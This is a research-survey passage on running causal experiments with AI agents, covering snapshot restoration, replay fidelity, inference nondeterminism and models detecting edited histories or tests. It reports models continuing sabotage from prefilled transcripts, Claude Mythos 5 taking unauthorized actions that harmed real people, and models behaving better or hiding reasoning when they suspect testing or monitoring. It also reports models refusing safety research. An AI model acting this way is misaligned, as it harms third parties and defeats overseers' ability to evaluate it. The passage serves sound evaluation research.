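Letting the agents talk to each other helped Mythos Preview a lot but did not help Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

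The document and the safety lead form a two-by-two factorial design. If their effects were additive, they would raise the average score by 41.6 points, but the actual gain was 31.8. At least part of this shortfall is a ceiling effect, since the separate gains for Mythos Preview add up to 132 points on a 100-point scale.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviors in a regression reduced the single agent's advantage by 84%, from 24.1 points to 3.9.

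Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that this percentage is not a causal estimate. They randomized the type of team, so they can estimate its total causal effect on the score, but they did not randomize whether the agents tested the program. Teams that tested it may also have been more careful in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final score when it labeled the transcript, which could have influenced the labels even though it was instructed to support each one with a quotation. In a stronger test, the harness would automatically run the finished program for a random half of the teams and show those teams the results.

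The findings also varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the safety lead raised the average score by only 1.5 points. The three behaviors explained 16% of the single agent's advantage on this task, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but the smallest on the recommender.

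### From a short scenario to a long run

Most experiments on instructions and oversight use short scenarios, and Ruan and colleagues leave longer runs to future work. Gamage's data suggest that run length can matter a great deal. At turn 5, the added tools raised the share of Mistral Large 3's replies that broke at least one rule from 27% to 63%, but from turn 10 onward the difference never exceeded 10 percentage points in either direction. Nemotron 120B showed the opposite pattern. Its share was 90% without the added tools and 87% with them at turn 5, but 40% without them and 87% with them at turn 25. A five-turn test would therefore have overstated the tools' long-run effect on Mistral and missed it on Nemotron.

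A small effect on each decision can also add up. Suppose an instruction raises the chance of a violation per decision from 1% to 2%, an odds ratio of about 2. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions rises from 63% to 87%, an odds ratio of nearly 4. Over 1,000 decisions, a violation is almost certain either way, so a yes-or-no score for the whole run would show no effect, even though the number of violations doubles. Real decisions are not independent, because an agent can copy its earlier behavior or learn from a correction.

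The effect of a change also depends on when it happens. If the shop announces on the first day that a manager reviews every refund, the agent may check the policy more carefully and never save the wrong limit. If the announcement comes on the third day, the note and the script already exist. The shop can measure the effect of the early announcement by starting new runs with and without it. To measure the effect of the later one, the shop can restore copies of the run from the third day and add the announcement to half of them.

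A late change can also conflict with the history, as a partial reset can. If the experimenter removes a tool on the third day, the conversation still shows the agent using it, and the agent may waste several turns trying to call it. If the experimenter tells the agent about the removal, the agent in the other arm needs a similar message about a tool it has never used.

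## Checking that a restored run matches the original

Any experiment that continues a run from the middle assumes the restored copy is in the same state as the original. If the copy lacks a database row or has the wrong date, the agent may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the change under test. When both arms continue from the same faulty copy, the difference between them is still an effect of the change, but in a situation the original agent never faced.

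Experimenters return to an earlier point in three main ways:

- **Loading a snapshot.** They saved the files, databases and memory at that point and load them again.
- **Repeating the actions.** They start from a clean environment and carry out the recorded actions again. *ReplayRCA* does this, and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte before it intervenes.
- **Returning recorded results.** They restart the agent's software and feed it the recorded model and tool results, as Luan and colleagues do with SymTrace. The tool stops if the software makes a request that differs from the recorded one.

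Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that a recorded result is a faithful substitute only if it depends solely on the recorded input. Results from tools that read a clock or a database don't meet this condition. Returning an old "refund paid" message also doesn't pay the refund, so the experimenter has to update the order database separately before the run continues live.

### What a snapshot has to contain

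| State | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Conversation and instructions | The agent decides from different text |
| Files | The script that checks refunds is missing, or is a later version |
| Databases | An order that the agent has already refunded looks unrefunded |
| Clock | A purchase that was 29 days old is now 31 days old, so the correct answer changes |
| Position of the random-number generator | Simulated tools fail at different moments |
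| Running programs and open connections | A login that worked before no longer does |
| Model version and settings | A different model continues the run |

*Returning to Development States* (2026) tested a coding task that depended on a database outside the code repository. New agents that took over with only the saved code changes succeeded in none of five runs, the same as agents that started from scratch. New agents given a full snapshot, including the database, succeeded in four of five. In the failed run, the restore worked, but the agent overlooked a remaining step.

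The files and the running programs must be restored together. *DeltaBox* (2026), which presents a system that saves both within milliseconds, reports that some coding frameworks undo only the file edits, so programs still running no longer match the files. To save time, a checkpoint may store only the memory that changed since the previous checkpoint. *Planarian* (2026) describes how, after a restore, this can combine one process's recent changes with the older memory of an unrelated process. A connection to a real outside service is even harder to restore, because the snapshot doesn't include the server at the other end.

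### Exact replay and equal distributions

In exact replay, a restored run with the same random draws takes the same actions and gets the same results, bit for bit. Distributional equality is weaker. Individual continuations can differ, but each outcome y is equally likely from either state:

P(Y = y | restored state) = P(Y = y | original state)

Pakhomov and Nijkamp say the choice between exact replay and equal distributions depends on the estimand, the quantity the experiment measures. Measuring an effect on a rate, such as the 36-point effect of the bad history on wrong refunds, requires only that the restored and original runs have the same distribution of continuations, and that there are enough continuations. Answering a question about one particular run requires exact replay. To find out whether this customer would still have received her refund if an order lookup had not failed, the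 experimenter must keep every other chance event the same. Even then, the match lasts only until the edited run departs from the original. Shah notes that it is hard to keep random draws aligned once two conversations differ.

### Identical snapshots that replay differently

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots replay exactly. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose simulated tools can fail at random, and wrote their own snapshot software. A fixed program that knew the correct answers made the tool calls, so no model took part. The main version of the experiment had these steps:

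1. They chose 24 states, covering six kinds of task, two levels of difficulty and two points in the run.
2. They gave each state its own random seed and ran it with a 5% or 20% chance that any tool call would fail.
3. At the chosen point they saved a snapshot and computed its hash, a short code that changes if any of the saved data changes.
4. They let the live run continue to the end.
5. They loaded byte-identical copies of the snapshot into new processes started with the same seed, and let the fixed program continue from there.
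6. They compared which tool calls failed, the final state and the final grade.

| States that differed, out of 24 | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored snapshot | **9** | **20** |
| Five restored copies, compared with one another | 0 | 0 |
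| Live run and restored snapshot, with the generator's position saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots did not include the random-number generator's position in the sequence fixed by its seed, so a restored copy starts that sequence again from the beginning. Suppose a seed makes the 3rd, 14th and 20th tool calls fail, and the experimenter saves a snapshot after the 12th call. The second call after the snapshot fails in the live run, but the third fails in the restored copy.

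Five copies of that snapshot would all fail at their third call, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal the fault. The experimenter needs a separate reference, either the live continuation or a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions. The hash detected all 45 of the changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp deliberately made to saved fields, but it missed this fault because a hash cannot cover a field that was left out of the snapshot.

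Two unrelated sequences of tool failures would have differed in an estimated 11 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The restored runs therefore matched the live ones hardly more often than they would have by chance.

An evaluator who compared only the final grades would have missed all this and reported perfect agreement, because the fixed program retried each failed step up to ten times. Even at a 20% failure rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million, so the program almost always got the right answer, whichever calls failed.

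Pakhomov and Nijkamp first used one seed for all the states, and 18 and 24 of the restored runs differed. They added the separate seeds and the comparison among copies after seeing these results. This matters little for the main conclusion, because saving the generator's position removed every difference.

Exact replay requires restoring the random number generator's position. An experiment that measures rates can start from a different position, because a different set of tool failures is just as valid. A bigger problem for such an experiment is that 100 continuations started from the same position may all meet the same tool failures, and their average then reflects one set of failures instead of 100. The experiment should therefore give each continuation its own seed, and can use the same list of seeds in both arms.

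### A restore that did nothing

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a different fault in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They restored a run by copying its saved database files back into place, but the running software kept using the databases it already held in memory. The software raised no error, so they noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original. After they reset the databases in memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

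Like an incomplete reset, this fault can hide a real effect. If the shop copied a corrected order record into one arm, the agent in both arms would keep reading the damaged one. The problem arises for researchers who write their own snapshot software, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did. They did not test AppWorld's built-in save function.

How well a restored run appears to match the original also depends on what the experimenter compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs by an agent based on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They reran it once with the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, and once with the random-number generator reset before every step.

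| Runs that matched the record, out of 71 | Reconstructed settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from the printed text of login tokens, which includes a randomly chosen expiry time. Ignoring that text is reasonable when the recorded code runs again, but a live agent might react to it. In the four runs behind the gap in the second row, the test results matched even though the stored phone data really differed.

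One run passed every check under both settings. To test what would happen if it continued, Liu and Lu requested a password reset in both copies. The printed responses were identical, but the stored data differed because the copies were at different positions in the random sequence. Two different reset codes can work equally well, so this difference would rarely matter to an experiment that measures rates.

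A second test found a difference that could matter. The agent's 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens in one copy but the same token each time in the other. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the earliest one. The request succeeded in the first copy and failed in the second, where logging out had canceled the only token. AppWorld keeps its list of canceled tokens in memory, so comparing the databases could not have shown this difference.

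### Why a model does not repeat itself

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of additions changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the fastest way to add up the numbers depends on the size of the batch. The reply to one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. The numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that token may change too.

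The lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Two studies measured how much nondeterminism can affect scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open models ten times on the same questions and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of math contest problems had a standard deviation of about 9 points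 across 12 setups. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds less, accuracy was the same in all 12.

Researchers who run their own models can now avoid much of this. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made replies independent of the batch while adding 4% to 17% to the time per token, whereas existing deterministic modes add at least 67%. The serving program SGLang accepts a seed for each request, so replies can also be repeatable above temperature 0, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that such methods usually guarantee identical results only between runs on the same type of GPU.

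A restored run can differ from the original because the model reads its earlier messages all at once, whereas it first wrote them token by token, and this can change the order of the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) compared writing and reading with Llama 3.1 8B on two inference programs, SGLang and vLLM. In one deterministic configuration of SGLang, changing the batch did not affect the model's scores for the next token, but the scores from writing and reading were identical in only 3 of 384 comparisons. They matched every time in another SGLang configuration and in both configurations of vLLM. A test that only sends the same prompt repeatedly would not reveal this difference.

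Users of hosted models can't choose the serving software. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 pairs matched. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But even rare differences accumulate over a long run.

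In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested whether restored agents repeat their original actions when fixing real software bugs. Gonuguntla rebuilt each run to a point 30% or 70% of the way through by repeating the recorded commands, then let the same model continue at temperature 0. Every command's return code matched the record in 707 of 708 rebuilt runs. Even so, Qwen3-4B departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of the continuations, and Qwen3-14B in 50% to 53%. Gonuguntla thinks the models' different number formats probably explain the gap between them.

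A return code shows only whether a command reported success, so undetected differences in the files could explain some of these departures from the original runs. None of the 359 continuations changed whether the task succeeded, but this is weak reassurance because those runs originally succeeded at most 3% of the time.

An experimenter can restore the conversation from the recorded replies, but model randomness still affects what happens afterwards. Luan and colleagues, using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0, reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts when they reran the whole task and in 80.78% when they used SymTrace to restore the earlier steps. With a hosted model, the practical choice is usually to run many continuations and measure how often each outcome occurs.

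### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should support the claim with an intervention. The researcher can continue the agent from a restored state with that part of the history removed, replaced or attributed to a different speaker, or can use a method that others have validated against such experiments. The report should also include a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. In the refund case, the shop could produce one as follows:

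1. Decide whether the estimand needs exact replay or equal distributions, and fix the required agreement in advance.
2. Save snapshots at many points, and obtain a reference continuation for each, either from the live run or by repeating the recorded actions.
3. Restore each snapshot with its history unedited, using the same model, harness and provider as in the main experiment.
4. For exact replay, use the same random draws and report how many runs match. For equal distributions, compare how often the restored and reference runs end in a wrong refund.
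5. Damage some of the snapshots on purpose, to confirm that the comparison detects it.
6. Report every attempt, including restorations that crashed.

Failing to find a difference between two rates does not show that they are equal. If the agent pays wrong refunds in 60 of 100 reference runs and 58 of 100 restored runs, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +12 percentage points. If a shop had set a limit of 5 points, this result would not show that the difference was within it. Small samples are also weak evidence of exact replay. If the 24 states had been a random sample, a match on all of them would still be consistent with a fault in up to 14% of restorations.

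None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports such a certificate. Shah's tool is designed to calculate how often replayed actions match the originals, but Shah gives no figure. Gonuguntla's result of 707 out of 708 and the byte-for-byte checks in *ReplayRCA* come closer, but both cover only the steps before the intervention.

The case for the standard is still incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that neither of their own measurements meets it. Their replay experiment used one benchmark and ran a fixed program instead of a model, so it could not measure whether differences like these change what a model does. The program tried again after an unexpected error, whereas a model might try another tool or give up. But a model's behavior may already vary so much between runs that a misplaced random sequence adds little variation.

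A certificate also applies only to the kinds of action that were tested. The two AppWorld copies with different login tokens matched on every output, database change and test result that Liu and Lu had checked. They differed only when a program logged out and then tried to use an old token. If the shop tests its snapshots only with order lookups, it will not learn whether they are reliable for an agent that logs in and out.

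## When the model notices the manipulation or the test

An edited message can affect an agent through its content, but it can also make the agent suspect that someone has tampered with its history or is testing it. The arms of the experiment then differ in both the message's content and the agent's suspicion, so comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the content.

Suppose the shop in the refund case corrects the agent's old message about returns, and the correction in fact makes no difference. The agent pays 60% of the refunds it should refuse when it suspects nothing, and 10% when it suspects a test. It is suspicious in 10% of runs with the original message and in 40% with the corrected one, perhaps because the new sentence doesn't sound like its own. The rates of wrong refunds are:

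Original message = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

Corrected message = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

The correction appears to prevent 15 points of wrong refunds, but suspicion accounts for all of them. If suspicion has the same effect in both arms, and is otherwise unrelated to how the agent would behave:

Measured difference = effect of the content + (s₁ − s₀) × effect of suspicion

Here s₁ and s₀ are the shares of runs in the edited and unedited arms in which the agent suspects a test. If they are equal, the second term is zero and the comparison is fair. But if the agent suspects a test in every run of both arms, the result applies only to suspicious agents, and most customers will deal with an agent that doesn't suspect a test.

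### Three kinds of tampering

Text that an experimenter places in the model's own earlier turns is called a prefill. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured whether models can tell it from their own writing. They used 1,527 questions about trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model might refuse to continue harmful text no matter who wrote it. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text in one of three places:

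- **Reasoning.** The model continues from the start of a line of reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence.
- **Answer.** The model continues from roughly the first 25 words of a reply.
- **Earlier turn.** The conversation contains a complete earlier reply, and the user asks for a final answer.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects the tampering if it answers "not me" when they ask afterwards whether all its text was its own. It resists if its final answer differs from the inserted position, whether or not it notices anything odd. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference.

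| Where the text was | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning under the most favorable questioning. It never denied writing text that was its own. Its detection rates are probably underestimates, because it had to answer immediately.

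An agent that abandons an edited position hasn't necessarily noticed the edit. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), and they depended on different features of the text. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times higher, depending on the model, when the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it. Having another model rephrase the text barely affected resistance, but it multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It made no difference to detection for Gemini 3 Flash.

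Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of the insertions in the main test. But when Wang and colleagues rewrote the insertions in cutesy internet slang, Gemma detected 95.7% of them, so a model that misses one edit may catch a more obvious one.

Models rarely mention tampering unprompted. In another test, 14 models continued conversations, most of which included an assistant turn replaced with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at rating how likely a turn was to have come from elsewhere. It rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the models were simply asked to continue, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

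### Disowned transcripts

Some safety evaluations give a model a transcript in which an agent has already begun to misbehave, and check whether the model continues the misbehavior. Wang and colleagues did this with 500 synthetic transcripts of agents that stole model weights, sabotaged research or opened data without permission. After the model had replied, they asked it whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the transcripts.

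This figure has no control, which would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself had misbehaved as badly. Such transcripts are hard to obtain, but without them nobody can tell whether the model recognized another author's text or would disown any serious misconduct, including its own. This matters because, in the same paper, Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs on ordinary programming tasks, as well as those of other models.

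A separate test suggests that shocking content alone is not enough for a model to detect inserted text. With questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the opposing reasoning, up from 48.7% with trivial questions. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It treated the objectionable text as a leading question or as its own mistake. The long agent transcripts may have contained other clues, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them.

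Whether a model recognizes a prefill matters most when it passes the test. In a later continuation test by AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview will therefore sometimes continue sabotage from a prefilled history. Opus 4.7's result is harder to interpret, since the model may have declined only because it recognized the transcript as someone else's or the situation as a test.

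Evaluation software can add clues to a transcript that experimenters don't see. When Inspect, an evaluation program, reloaded saved transcripts by GPT-5.2, it could add a tag with an encoded identifier to the end of each assistant message. The tag appeared in the raw request to the model but not in Inspect's transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. It denied writing 34% of chat transcripts with the tags and 10% without them. For programming transcripts, the rate was 43% with the tags and 51% without them, but with 47 transcripts per arm, that difference could be due to chance. Experimenters should therefore compare the raw requests in the two arms, not just the displayed transcripts.

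Models may also judge authorship by whether the work succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim successful programming runs as their own. When shown a bug fix that Sonnet 4.5 had written, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied, "I remember the whole thinking process." This could bias experiments that repair or insert errors in a model's history. The model may accept a repaired history more readily because it looks more successful, and may suspect an inserted error even if it matches the model's style perfectly.

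### Looking for sabotage in a simulated laboratory

Suspicion can also come from the scenario itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 acted as research assistants inside an AI company, while another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. Each scenario had four parts that the experimenters could change:

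- the purpose of the research, such as reducing self-preservation or improving math performance
- the work involved, such as writing training data or summarizing experiments
- whether the research would change the assistant's own model or a different one
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

The experimenters found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. They refused much less when the work had an ordinary purpose. Telling them that the research concerned a different model made no overall difference.

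The models mentioned a test less often when the purpose was ordinary research. Some of the fall in refusals could therefore come from lower suspicion, although the reasons the models gave were mostly objections to the research. The threat to the assistant's own model also generally made the early Opus 4.5 more suspicious. The threat had no overall effect on refusals, but this could be because two opposing effects cancelled out.

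To make the tests more realistic, Souly and colleagues built a harness that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code, reran them there, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most scored below the 50% expected from guessing. But the models could still easily tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the work was unusually sensitive.

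Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task. Better simulation can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but they argue that it does less harm if deployed agents receive the same tasks, since those agents would have the same suspicions in deployment. That argument doesn't apply to tasks that no deployed agent has yet received. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that their study can't rule out a model that commits sabotage only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

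### Counting after a rollback

The model playing the user could also roll the conversation back and try another approach, which it often did when the assistant refused or mentioned a test. One run could contain several branches, so it is unclear whether a run counts as suspicious if the assistant mentioned a test in the first branch but not in the second. Souly and colleagues report three measures: one for the last branch, one for any branch, and one averaged over the branches of each run.

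The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an agent mentions a test in 30% of branches, and the evaluator rolls back after each mention, up to twice per run:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any branch | 0.3 | 30% |
| Average over branches | 0.21 × ½ + 0.063 × ⅔ + 0.027 × 1 | 17.4% |
| Last branch | 0.3³ | 2.7% |

In the middle row, 0.21 is the chance of one mention followed by a clean branch, 0.063 is the chance of two mentions followed by a clean branch, and 0.027 is the chance of three mentions. The agent is the same in every row. The last branch shows whether the evaluator can eventually find a convincing approach, and Souly and colleagues use it this way to compare harnesses. It is a poor basis for comparing the arms of a causal experiment, because an edit that arouses suspicion also gives the agent more attempts. Using only the first branch, or forbidding rollbacks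 in both arms, avoids this problem.

Averaged over branches, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. Newer models do so far more often. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The tests differ, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely, and a model that considers the possibility may then reject it. But at a rate this high, an experimenter can hardly expect many runs without suspicion.

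### How much suspicion changes behavior

Knowing about a test may have made little difference to how older models behaved. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added a sentence to a programming task saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the sentence added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Claude Fable 5.1, it fell from 57% to 53%.

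If these differences of 27 and 4 points were the full effect of suspicion, an edit that made the model suspicious in an extra 30% of runs would bias a comparison by about 8 points for Fable 5.2 and 1 point for Fable 5.1. The true effect could be larger, because the models were probably already suspicious in some runs without the sentence. It could also be smaller, if the sentence worked partly as a hint to behave well. The post calls its results tentative, and they come from a single environment.

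Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause.

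Experimenters can't assume that suspicion always makes an agent look safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic, which had access to the same incident, disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

### Sham edits and the model's own words

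A sham edit serves as a placebo for history edits by rewording the original passage without changing its meaning. In the refund case, one arm would keep the original message, a second (the sham) would reword it but leave the limit at 60 days, and a third would reword it and change the limit to 30 days.

In the opening example, if the sham made the agent suspicious in 35% of runs, the rate of wrong refunds would be 42.5%. Comparing the correction with the sham would then give a false benefit of 2.5 points instead of 15.

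In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some of the inserted text agreed with the model's usual preference, which makes it close to a sham. Opus 4.5's odds of detecting opposing text were only 1.7 times its odds of detecting agreeing text. At that ratio, a detection rate of 34% for opposing text corresponds to about 23% for agreeing text, so most of the suspicion would also occur in a sham arm. For Gemini 3 Flash the ratio was 3.7, so a sham would remove less of the bias. A sham also cannot reproduce suspicion that comes from a contradiction, for example when the corrected limit no longer matches a later message.

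Another remedy is to have the tested model write the edit, but this is not enough by itself. Opus 4.5 still detected text it had written 9% to 35% of the time. It had written the text on request, for a position it didn't hold, and the result differed from its usual answers. When Wang and colleagues gave it five of its ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for answers and earlier turns. For Sonnet 4.5, detection of inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

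This is the most effective remedy they tested, but resistance fell much less, and the test might have revealed more detection if the question had allowed the model to reason. Imitation by a different model is riskier, because in the test with 14 models, turns that one model had written in another's style looked slightly more suspicious to several models than ordinary replacements did.

### Measuring suspicion in every arm

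Even with these precautions, the experimenter should measure suspicion in each arm, including the untouched one. Asking the model whether it is suspicious can itself arouse suspicion, so the question has to come after the outcome or go to a separate copy of the run. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance about inserted text, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 points. In the earlier-turn condition, the model also abandoned more genuine answers, up from 1% to 12%.

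Searching the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test avoids this problem but misses unspoken suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its published report on the models' abilities and risks, notes that Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalize its awareness of a test. The treatment can also affect how often agents mention a test. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Agents in an arm that announces a monitor could therefore mention a test less often while being more suspicious.

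Discarding the suspicious runs and comparing the rest can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of the agent's runs are careful and get 20% of refunds wrong, and the other half are careless and get 80% wrong. An edit has no effect on refunds but makes every careful run suspicious. The unedited arm gets 50% of refunds wrong. After the experimenter discards the suspicious runs, only careless ones remain in the edited arm, so its rate is 80%. It is safer to keep every run and report the difference in suspicion next to the difference in outcomes.

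### Suppressing the representation of a test

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can try to change its suspicion that it is being tested. They find a pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and suppress it while the model works, which is called steering. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, suppressing the pattern increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Both results suggest that ordinary tests make these models look somewhat safer than they are.

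For newer models, the available figures mostly show how common the awareness is. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the behavioral effects as modest so far, but peralice's results for Fable 5.2 are a reason not to assume the same of later models.

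A causal experiment could include steering as a second factor. The shop could run the original and the corrected message, each with and without suppression. If the correction lowers the wrong-refund rate by 15 points without suppression but not at all with it, suspicion probably produced the benefit. The steering needs a sham version too, such as an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, because disturbing a model's activations can impair its work for reasons unrelated to tests. The shop would also need to be able to change the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't do.

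## How many runs are needed and what they cost

Each placebo, sham edit or extra factor adds an arm to an experiment, and each arm needs enough runs to distinguish an effect from chance. The cost depends on the number and length of the runs, and both can be large with long-running agents.

### Searching a 60-step run

Suppose an agent fails after 60 steps, and the experimenters want to redraw each step with five continuations. A continuation from step 1 takes about 60 new steps, one from step 2 takes 59, and one from step 60 takes a single step. If the continuations end where the original run did, the total is:

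5 × (60 + 59 + … + 1) = 5 × 60 × 61 / 2 = 9,150 steps

That is about 150 times as many steps as the original run. The number of steps grows with the square of the run's length, so the same search of a 600-step run would take about 900,000 steps, or 1,500 times as many as the run itself.

The number of input tokens grows even faster, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step, and the conversation keeps getting longer. If each step adds the same amount of text, searching the 60-step run uses about 200 times as many input tokens as the original run. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

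The full search doesn't need a separate placebo arm, because the redraw from each step also serves as the placebo for the step before it. For example, repeating the original action at step 20 and letting the agent continue is the same as redrawing from step 21.

Testing fewer steps saves much more:

| Search, with five continuations per point | Points tested | New steps | Multiple of the original run |
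|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60 | 9,150 | 153 |
| 17 irreversible actions, evenly spread | 17 | about 2,600 | 43 |
| Every tenth step, then the nine steps in the worst interval | 15 | about 2,200 | 36 |
| Halving | 6 | about 900 | 15 |

The second row uses the average number of irreversible actions in a *ReplayRCA* run. This is a sensible choice for finding where a supervisor could still have stopped the agent, but it can miss an earlier cause, such as the agent opening an outdated policy.

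In a binary search, the experimenters first continue the run from step 31. If the agent usually succeeds from there, the damaging step comes later, and they try step 46 next. If it usually fails, the damage has already happened, and they try step 16. Six tests are enough for 60 steps, because 2⁶ = 64.

Halving assumes that the agent's chance of success drops at one step and stays low. Suppose instead that it falls from 80% to 20% at step 10, recovers to 70% at step 25 when the agent notices its mistake, and falls to 10% at step 45. The success rate in the test at step 31 is high, so the search moves to the second half and never examines step 10. Gradual failures, which Shen and colleagues found to be common, also violate the assumption.

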